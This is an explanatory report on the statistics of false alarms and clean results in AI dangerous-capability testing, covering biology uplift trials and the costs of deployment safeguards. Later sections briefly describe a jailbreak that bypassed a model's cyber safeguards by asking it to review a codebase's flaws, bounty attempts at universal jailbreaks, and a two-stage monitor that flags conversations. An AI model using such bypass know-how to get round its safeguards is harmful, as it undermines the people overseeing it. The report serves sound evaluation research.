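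Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and the grader's mistakes can cause false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the effect of these mistakes on the measured rate. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 10% of harmless ones as harmful. If 5% of a model's answers are truly harmful, the grader will mark 14% as harmful (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%). If the alarm threshold is 10%, this is a false alarm, because the true rate is only half the threshold.

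A model exactly at the 10% limit would get 18% from this judge, so the evaluator can correct for the judge's errors by moving the line for its scores to 18%. But the evaluator can only estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have also marked. Feng and colleagues lower the line to allow for that uncertainty, because they want to avoid clearing an unsafe model. Their formula gives a line of about 13% when the judge marks 10,000 answers and people mark 100, ten of them harmful. The harmless model, at 14%, would then fail more often than not. If people marked 1,000 answers, with the same proportion harmful, the line would be about 16% and the model would almost always pass.

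Even a judge that agrees closely with people can produce many false positives. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between groups with no real difference, where a sound test should find a difference 5% of the time. In one case the judge's agreement with people was 0.81 on a standard scale, a level usually described as almost perfect, but the false positive rate was still about 37%. Arawjo then analysed 860 real essays on four topics, which six AI judges had scored. The judges' average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while trained human raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The judges had been slightly generous to one topic and slightly harsh on another, so adding more essays would only have made the false finding look more certain.

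Trials that compare people working with and without a model could go wrong in the same way. AI judges tend to favour long, confident writing, which participants may well produce with a model's help. Arawjo recommends having people mark at least 30 randomly chosen items in each group and using their marks to correct the result. In the essay example, the corrected test found a difference in only 5% of repeated draws.

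A benchmark's scoring rule can reward a judge for raising false alarms. In one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The headline score gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. A judge that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. The model best at recognising safe records got 97% of them right and scored only 0.702. An evaluator who chose a judge by this score could easily end up with one that flags too many safe records.

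Small samples make false alarms more likely. Suppose a test's alarm line is a 20% success rate and a harmless model succeeds 10% of the time. The model will reach the line by luck 26% of the time in ten attempts, but only 0.2% of the time in 100. Counting even one success in eight attempts as a positive is riskier still. This rule helps detect an ability that a model shows only occasionally, but if a grader wrongly credits 5% of failed attempts, a model that fails every attempt will still trigger a false alarm 34% of the time.

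A single harmful answer can even be reassuring. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts used to distinguish a worrying rate of harmful answers from a rate half as high. If the worrying rate is above about 0.27%, one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because the worrying rate would produce more than one on average. An evaluator who treats any harmful answer as an alarm would draw the opposite conclusion.

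Proxy tasks may predict real harm poorly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests first checking that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. A task could pass this check and still leave most of the variation unexplained. More attempts or better marking won't reduce this kind of error. If Anthropic was right that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, both positives on the CB-2 tests were false alarms, and running the tests a hundred more times would have given the same result.

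Test results can understate risk as well as overstate it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Both errors can occur together if a test draws out only part of a model's ability and the evaluator overestimates how much harm that ability could do.

Nobody has published a measured false alarm rate for a whole battery of dangerous capability tests. To measure one, evaluators would need models that lack the capability but are strong enough to score near the alarm thresholds, and they have no sure way to identify such models. Toxicologists, by contrast, have checked a standard battery of three tests against chemicals of known effect. The 5% in the examples above is only a statistical convention, and the real rate for an AI test could be much higher or lower.

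### Correcting for many tests

Statisticians have several ways to keep false alarms from accumulating. These methods start from each test's p-value, which here means the chance that a model without the capability would score at least as high as the model tested.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across ten tests at or below 5%, it counts only results with a p-value of 0.5% or less. A variant, the Šidák correction, solves the accumulation formula for the per-test threshold and gets 0.51%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that the Šidák correction assumes the tests are independent, while Bonferroni works however the tests are related.

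Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni but misses fewer real effects. It puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, flagging results until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5%, and so on, and flags every result up to the last one that passes.

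Here is how the methods treat ten invented results, five of which have p-values above 0.05:

| p-value | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 0.0052 | Positive | Positive | Positive | – |
| 0.012 | Positive | Positive | – | – |
| 0.018 | Positive | Positive | – | – |
| 0.030 | Positive | – | – | – |
| Five above 0.05 | – | – | – | – |

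Benjamini–Hochberg suits a battery of tests better than its leniency suggests. If a model has none of the capabilities tested, any positive is false, and the method still keeps the chance of getting one at or below 5% when the tests are independent. It becomes more lenient only when some of the positives are real.

All of these methods make it harder to detect a real danger. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the amount of data needed by about 2.11. Without the extra data, a test that would have caught a real effect 80% of the time will catch it only about 50% of the time with ten comparisons, 41% with 20, and 34% with 40. So if a developer using this correction goes from ten tests to 20, each of the original ten becomes less sensitive. Restoring the 80% with ten tests would take about 1.7 times the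 data, which would raise the wages for the hypothetical human trial described earlier from $160,000 to about $270,000.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as AI tests often do. Arawjo recommends methods that account for the overlap, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, if each test has at least 30 items.

Evaluators also have to decide which results to correct together. They might include every test in the battery, only those for one capability, or every test at every checkpoint, and the choice can change which results are statistically significant. If they choose after seeing the results, they can leave out the inconvenient ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, deals with this by correcting across all the comparisons it runs. However, many alarm lines in AI testing are fixed scores with no p-value, such as Anthropic's 0.80 for long virology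 tasks. To correct for multiple tests, a developer would have to raise these lines, and would first need to know how often harmless models cross them.

Correcting for multiple tests adds false alarms, instead of reducing them, when the developer has to prove that a capability is absent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the model as dangerous until the results show otherwise. For testing several capabilities at once, they offer a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of clearing a dangerous model. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success. With ten capabilities and the correction, the evaluator needs 528 for each. The extra attempts make a harmless model that occasionally succeeds by luck more likely to fail the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi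 also found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had used too few attempts to support their claims.

Vaccaro and colleagues object to strict corrections, such as Bonferroni, in trials of how much a model helps people do harm. They argue that these corrections "can hide real risks", and that missing a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They want researchers to report effect sizes and results with and without correction, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. This is sound advice for a single trial, where readers can weigh the evidence themselves. But when a developer runs a battery of tests under a fixed rule that any positive result delays release, reporting both results doesn't determine whether to delay until the developer has said which one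 triggers the rule.

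## What a positive or a clean result is worth

To judge how seriously to take a positive result, an evaluator needs to know the test's error rates and have some idea of how likely the model was to have the capability before anyone tested it. Bayes' rule combines the two.

### The same test at different prevalences

Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If prevalence is 2%, then out of every 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A positive result is correct 18 times out of 116, or about 16% of the time. If prevalence is 50%, the test flags 450 dangerous models and 50 harmless ones, and a positive result is correct 90% of the time.

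| Prevalence | Chance that a flagged model has the capability | Chance that a cleared model has it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |

The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance that the model has the capability divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often dangerous models produce that result divided by how often harmless ones do. For a positive on this test, the ratio is 90%/10%, or 9, so odds of 2 to 98 become 18 to 98. For a clean result, it is 10%/90%, or one ninth. Two evaluators who agree on the score and the quality of the test can still disagree about the danger if they started from different odds.

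Cancer screening is an example of testing at low prevalence. In *Overall and Multiphasic Findings*, Prorok, Wright and colleagues (2018) counted 906,064 examinations across the whole PLCO trial, of which 72,820 (8%) were positive. Only 4.2% of the positives were true, which means about 3,060 cancers and almost 70,000 false alarms. The tests wrongly flagged about 7.7% of examinations where there was no cancer, a lower rate than the invented test above, but they found only 3.38 cancers per 1,000 examinations because there were so few to find.

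A positive result in the trial was still a good reason to do a second test, though not to operate. Assuming the tests caught 90% of cancers, a positive raised the chance of cancer from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 24.

### How common dangerous models are

Where a dangerous capability is rare, AI developers are in the same position as the cancer doctors, and most of their alarms will be false. This is probably still true for smaller models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Mythos 5, would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make chemical or biological weapons. Most alarms may also be false for the rarest capabilities, such as designing a new kind of weapon.

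For the strongest models of late 2026, dangerous capabilities are no longer unlikely in two areas. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, and thought that without safeguards the model could also significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and Mythos 5.1 followed. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical threshold. The successor to a model with one of these capabilities will almost certainly have it too, so the odds that it is dangerous are high before testing starts.

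These are the developers' own judgements. No one has confirmed them by observing an actual attempt to build a weapon, and some of the rise in apparent prevalence may reflect the developers' caution. But if prevalence among frontier models is near 80%, a positive on the invented test only raises the chance that a model has the dangerous capability from 80% to 97%. A clean result would be wrong almost a third of the time. If Anthropic's next large model scored poorly on a virology test, evaluators should first check whether it had refused the questions or run out of tokens.

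In these areas, developers now need to know how severe the danger is, and a test with a single alarm level is not much use for that. Anthropic's exercise with biologists is more informative. In one scenario with Mythos 5.2, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report from the exercise, with this or any earlier model, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model saves experts a great deal of time but does not yet give them a workable plan. Mowshowitz doubts that this method will give advance warning of the first model to cross the CB-2 threshold.

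Prevalence for CB-2 itself is harder to judge. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. If the chance that a new model meets CB-2 has risen from, say, 2% to 10%, a positive result on the same test that used to be right 16% of the time is now right half the time. An evaluator who kept dismissing positives because past ones were false would be using an outdated prevalence.

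### Why a clean result can mean so little

Passing a test proves that a model can do at least what the test required, but failing doesn't prove that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a particular kind. When another team gave the model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

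Even if evaluators elicit a model's best performance, a clean result may contain little information. Kaur gives a way to measure this. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 from a safer one with half that rate. The evaluator tries 520 prompts, the size of the well-known set AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. The worse model would produce this result 59% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰) and the safer one 77% of the time (0.9995⁵²⁰), so the likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or 0.77. An evaluator who initially considered the two equally likely should lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to 44%.

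The same 520 prompts are much more informative when the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. The worse model would produce a clean result only 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the safer one. The likelihood ratio is 0.07, so a clean result lowers the chance that the model is the worse one from 50% to 7%.

| Harm rate to rule out, against half that rate | Chance of the worse model after 520 clean prompts, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
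|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. If an evaluator can run 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds for harm rates below about 1 in 72,000. For dangers this rare, Kaur thinks evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

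The prompts also have to be independent, but most sets contain many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variations and the model's answers to them are slightly correlated (0.1), 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to raise the ceiling. It is usually better to find a test on which dangerous and harmless models behave very differently. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. An evaluator would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get the same effect at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

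If a campaign instead succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones, five failures in a row lower the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only 7.6. Both campaigns have the same success rate against dangerous models, so an evaluator who looks only at that figure can't tell which one is worth running. These calculations also assume that each campaign is separate. A hundred questions from a specialist who adapts each one to the last answer count as one trial.

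Evaluators rarely know these success rates. To measure the first, they need a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how well their procedures do on them. If a new model recognises the test and the reference model doesn't, the measured rate will be too high. The success rate against harmless models, like any false alarm rate, is even harder to measure.

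### From benchmarks to the laboratory

When models still scored below human experts on biology benchmarks, developers could cite these clean results as evidence that the danger was low. METR (2026) says that this stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models, working as agents, now also match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology and software, such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot.

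Novices can use some of this ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

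Making a weapon takes laboratory work, for which a trial with people can serve as a confirmatory test. An early pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), had only ten novices. Those with AI seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the day, without safety classifiers. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and no human guidance. Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that carries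 a fluorescent marker. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, completing all three tasks (p = 0.759). The AI group did show signs of benefiting from the models. It succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

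Many experts found the result surprising and reassuring, but the trial was too small to provide much evidence about a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. If it also had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the likelihood ratio of its clean result is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone who had thought a doubling as likely as no effect would lower their estimate of its probability from 50% to 40%. A significant result would have multiplied the odds that AI had this effect by about seven. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completion, so its clean result would lower the probability of that effect from 50% to 22%.

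Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues say that before anyone calls a model safe, researchers should set the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the true effect is below it. Their example is a fivefold improvement. The pooled estimate would rule that out, but it would not rule out a twofold improvement. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

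The result may have aged quickly. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat records and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. They found that 27 people had used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a chance of succeeding, and 12 of them (41%) did. Earlier, it had looked as if 56 participants in the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that the difficulty lay in the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to bad advice from the models, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

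This weakens the argument that novices will fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only through practice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial can't settle this for current models, because METR counted four new frontier models released while the trial was running. METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months instead of for every release. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

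### Trials of written plans

Trials in which novices write plans are quicker to run, and one by Amazon shows the difference between an initial positive result and a confirmed one. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 novices plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, one had an unreleased model from the start, and one planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

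Gupta and colleagues tested whether at least 10% of the plans written with the model reached the level of expert instruction. All four areas met this criterion, with between 19% and 69% of plans doing so. Their criterion for real help was stricter. Access to the model had to improve the plans by at least 10% of the scoring scale, and the difference had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Only radiological attacks met this criterion. If the stricter criterion is right, three of the four positive results under the first were false.

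Four results are too few to estimate a predictive value, and the stricter criterion may have missed something in the chemical area, where revising with the model improved the practical side of the plans almost enough to count. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate which would have worked. But the expert-level criterion clearly does little to separate dangerous areas from harmless ones, which is Kaur's point about discrimination. Gupta and colleagues concluded that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of the model and no longer distinguishes one area from another.

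Small trials can also produce clean results that are too weak to use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how much two models, Kimi K3 and an early version of Reflection's own Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The sample was small and included one outlier, and the difference between the models was not significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A comparison between two models can show which helps more, but showing that neither helps also requires a group without AI and enough participants to detect a difference. Reflection did treat the trial as only one input to its decision, and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

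### Treating an unclear result as a positive

Some developers apply safeguards unless they can rule the danger out. To see what this does, suppose that evaluators test 100 models and sort the results into three groups instead of two:

| Invented result | Has the capability | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly high | 7 | 3 |
| Unclear | 2 | 27 |
| Clearly low | 1 | 60 |

If only a clearly high result counts as a positive, the developer flags ten models, seven of them dangerous, and misses three dangerous ones. If an unclear result also counts, the developer flags 39 models, only nine of them (23%) dangerous, and misses one dangerous model. Counting unclear results therefore catches two more dangerous models but adds 27 false alarms, or 13.5 for each extra dangerous model caught. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

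In Kaur's general version of this, if a miss is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release a model without extra safeguards only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to L. The odds in the table are 1 to 13.5 for an unclear result and 1 to 60 for a clearly low one. With L at 50, the developer should flag models with unclear results and pass those with clearly low ones. With L at 100, even a clearly low result isn't enough, and the developer needs another test. Someone who believes that a miss could lead to a catastrophe will choose a high L, and this is the main argument for the rule. A high L also means that a positive can deserve a response even if it is probably false.

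The rule also gives developers a reason to build better tests. If unclear results count as clean, a developer with vague tests can release its models freely. The news site gentic.news argues that developers' current methods are already biased towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. When developers have to rule the danger out, they can avoid safeguards they think unnecessary by building a more precise test. They might also be tempted to accept a weak clean result, so somebody has to check that the test could have found the danger.

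The rule's main weakness is that its positives become less informative as tests saturate. In the extreme case, all 100 models get unclear results and the developer flags every one. A flagged model then has a 10% chance of having the capability, the same as before the test. The developer could have skipped the test, saved the money, and applied the safeguards to every model that strong.

Anthropic's experience in 2025 can support either side. According to gentic.news, the company applied its stronger ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had reached the threshold. Participants in that year's laboratory trial could use Opus 4, among other models, and the trial found no significant effect on the main outcome. The concern may therefore have been unfounded for novices working in a laboratory. But in 2026 Anthropic began treating several of its models as having CB-1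 capabilities, and by then it had a year's experience with the safeguards. METR notes that the recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

How strict the rule should be also depends on whether the developer can restrict the model after release. METR argues that a company running a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, so a few months of uncertainty may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back, so an unclear result should count for more.

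Developers can also respond to an unclear result with only some of the safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but still introduced some protections aimed at that level of danger, and gentic.news suggests writing such intermediate warning levels into the rules. A partial response would be less burdensome than a full one if the alarm turned out to be false. Intermediate levels would also let a developer say openly that it doesn't know, which is difficult with a single yes-or-no threshold.

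## What a positive result sets in motion

A positive test usually leads to more tests, and often to restrictions and delays after that. Medical researchers call such a chain a cascade. They have measured the cost of several, including one that begins with a $50 test that is unnecessary under medical guidelines.

### A heart tracing before eye surgery

Cataract surgery carries little risk, and routine tests beforehand don't make it safer. Some American doctors still order an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 110,183 cataract patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. All were 66 or older and had no known heart disease. Of these, 12,408 had an electrocardiogram. Within 90 days, 1,978 of those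 tested (16%) had at least one event that could plausibly have followed from the test, such as another heart test or a visit to a cardiologist. A quarter of those 1,978 patients had four or more such events.

Many older people have heart tests and see cardiologists anyway, so the 16% overstates the effect of the tracing. Ganguli and colleagues therefore compared these patients with 97,775 others who had no heart test before surgery, and adjusted for differences in age, sex, illness and a few other characteristics.

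| In the following 90 days | With tracing | Without | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up events per 100 patients | 50.4 | 37.0 | 10.9 |
| Heart tests per 100 patients | 29.5 | 19.9 | 8.0 |
| First visits to a heart specialist per 100 patients | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Treatments per 100 patients | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Spending on such events per patient | $1,789 | $1,201 | $565 |

About three-quarters of the events in the tracing group would probably have happened without the tracing, which leaves about 11 extra events per 100 patients. If doctors meant some of the later tests as further preparation for surgery, the figure drops to about five, with almost no change in cost. Across Medicare, the extra care cost about $35 million a year, compared with $3.3 million for the tracings.

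Doctors chose who got the tracing, so the two groups may have differed in ways that insurance claims don't show. For example, patients who had it lived in areas with more cardiologists, and the adjustment didn't account for this. The comparison group excluded anyone who had a heart test before surgery for any reason, which probably made it healthier than average. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the tracing group, three times the difference in heart-related spending. The tracing may have led to care for other conditions, but the patients who had it may also have been sicker, in which case the cascade cost less than $565 per patient. The study also left out new prescriptions, anxiety and anything that happened after 90 days, which pushes the estimate down. Ganguli and colleagues didn't try to separate useful follow-up from useless follow-up, and some patients may have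 benefited.

Pickering, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, made a similar comparison in the Veterans Health Administration, the US public health system for military veterans. Among 635,824 veterans having low-risk procedures, those who had an electrocardiogram received 52 extra services per 100 people, at an extra cost of $138 per person. For an unneeded chest X-ray, the figures were 62 services and $152. The electrocardiogram led to almost five times as many extra services as in the Medicare study, for about a quarter of the money. This comparison is rough, because the two teams studied different operations and may have counted services differently. But a long cascade can evidently be cheap if it consists mostly of repeat tests and routine visits, as it did for the veterans. It does much more harm when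 it ends in an invasive procedure, as false alarms in the PLCO trial often did.

The size of a cascade also depends on who responds to the result. In the Medicare study, the odds of follow-up were 26% higher when a heart specialist performed the tracing than when a primary care doctor did. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that doctors may find it easier to skip the first test than to ignore a result they feel obliged to pursue.

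### Real cancers that needed no treatment

A correct positive can also lead to a series of wasteful steps. South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't include the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra for about $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, reported that by 2011 the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times what it had been in 1993. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed that year, and almost all patients had some or all of the gland surgically removed. Deaths from the disease stayed level, at a few hundred a year. The surgery damaged calcium control in about 11% of patients and paralysed the vocal cords of about 2%.

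The ultrasound had found real cancers, but most were so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. Positive predictive value doesn't reveal it, because each of these cancers counts as a true positive. An AI test could mislead similarly if it correctly detected an ability that adds little to what attackers can already do, perhaps because older models or ordinary software provide it. A developer can avoid some of this by defining its capability thresholds in terms of real-world harm, but then it has to judge how much harm an ability adds.

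### From a positive to a blocked user

After a model tests positive on an automated test, the developer usually tries to find out how much it can really do. Anthropic may skip human trials and expert red teaming for models that don't push the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the conclusion. For Mythos 5.1 it used outside specialists and, for the first time, some of its own science fellows, who tried to design an agent capable of mass harm. The results can be hard to interpret. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. In the crop disease exercise, graders couldn't reliably tell general biologists' plans from those of plant disease specialists, but the specialists caught a technical problem that the model had missed.

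If the developer decides that the danger is real, or can't rule it out, it has to build safeguards and then test them. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company, government testers and private companies spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, more than 1,000 hours of attempts in a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

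The cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, its successor, work in two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags any that relate to cyberattacks. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most of Anthropic's products, a less capable Claude model answers the blocked requests.

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. Customers objected, and Anthropic and more than 100 of them then developed a replacement in which each company stores the data on its own cloud systems. This work followed from the judgement that the model was dangerous enough to need closer monitoring.

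The last step in the cascade affects users. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had deliberately set them to be cautious, and at launch they stopped most requests about biology and chemistry. It hasn't said how many of the affected users were harmless, but almost all of them probably were. If one session in 10,000 involved an attacker, and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, including every attacker's, only one in 500 of the affected sessions would involve an attacker.

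Many of those blocks are intentional. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the safeguards weren't meant to stop that kind of request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxins from snake venom. If the safeguards blocked a harmless chemist doing similar work today, they would be working as designed, and the block wouldn't count as a false positive. Published reductions in false positives are therefore a poor measure of how often legitimate researchers lose access.

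Such researchers can apply for vetted access, but getting it takes time. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. In August it acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, announced that the first participants had joined the Life Sciences Verification Program, while most scientists were still waiting for enrolment to open. A similar programme for cyber defenders didn't yet include Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use.

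Researchers can lose useful help while they wait for access. In Anthropic's tests, almost half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target did so, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Finding such proteins is an early step in developing many drugs. Researchers without vetted access can still use a weaker Claude model or other tools, so the loss is the difference between those and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic hasn't measured that difference for ordinary laboratories.

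### One report and a 19-day suspension

An alarm can also be about a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order the company received on June 12, within days of the release. The government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

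The order gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of one way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor flaws that were already public and that other available models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. If its account was right, though, the case resembles the Korean cancers, because the bypass was real but gave attackers almost nothing new.

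Two weeks after the order, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable, Fortune (2026) reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says the export controls ended on June 30, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* says Fable 5 returned on July 1. It now had an additional classifier, which Anthropic says stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

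Because of a single report, customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and faced more false blocks afterwards. Cyber defenders also went two weeks without the strongest tool Anthropic offered them. One reason may be that governments and developers had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which makes it harder to agree on a proportionate response. Anthropic later proposed such a scale. No capability test caused this suspension, but an unclear test result could lead to a similar dispute.

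### The price of a danger and the price of a false alarm

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The 5.1-point gap amounts to three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 to 2 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

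The loss also depends on what happens after a block. When the safeguards intervened on Terminal-Bench, a weaker Claude model finished the task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where they intervened. The Terminal-Bench gap between the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was only about three points, even though Fable 5's safeguards triggered more often. That smaller gap may be noise, but users also lose more from each block as the difference in ability between the main model and its substitute grows. Terminal-Bench includes work such as computational biology, which the safeguards are likely to catch, so the loss on everyday tasks is probably smaller.

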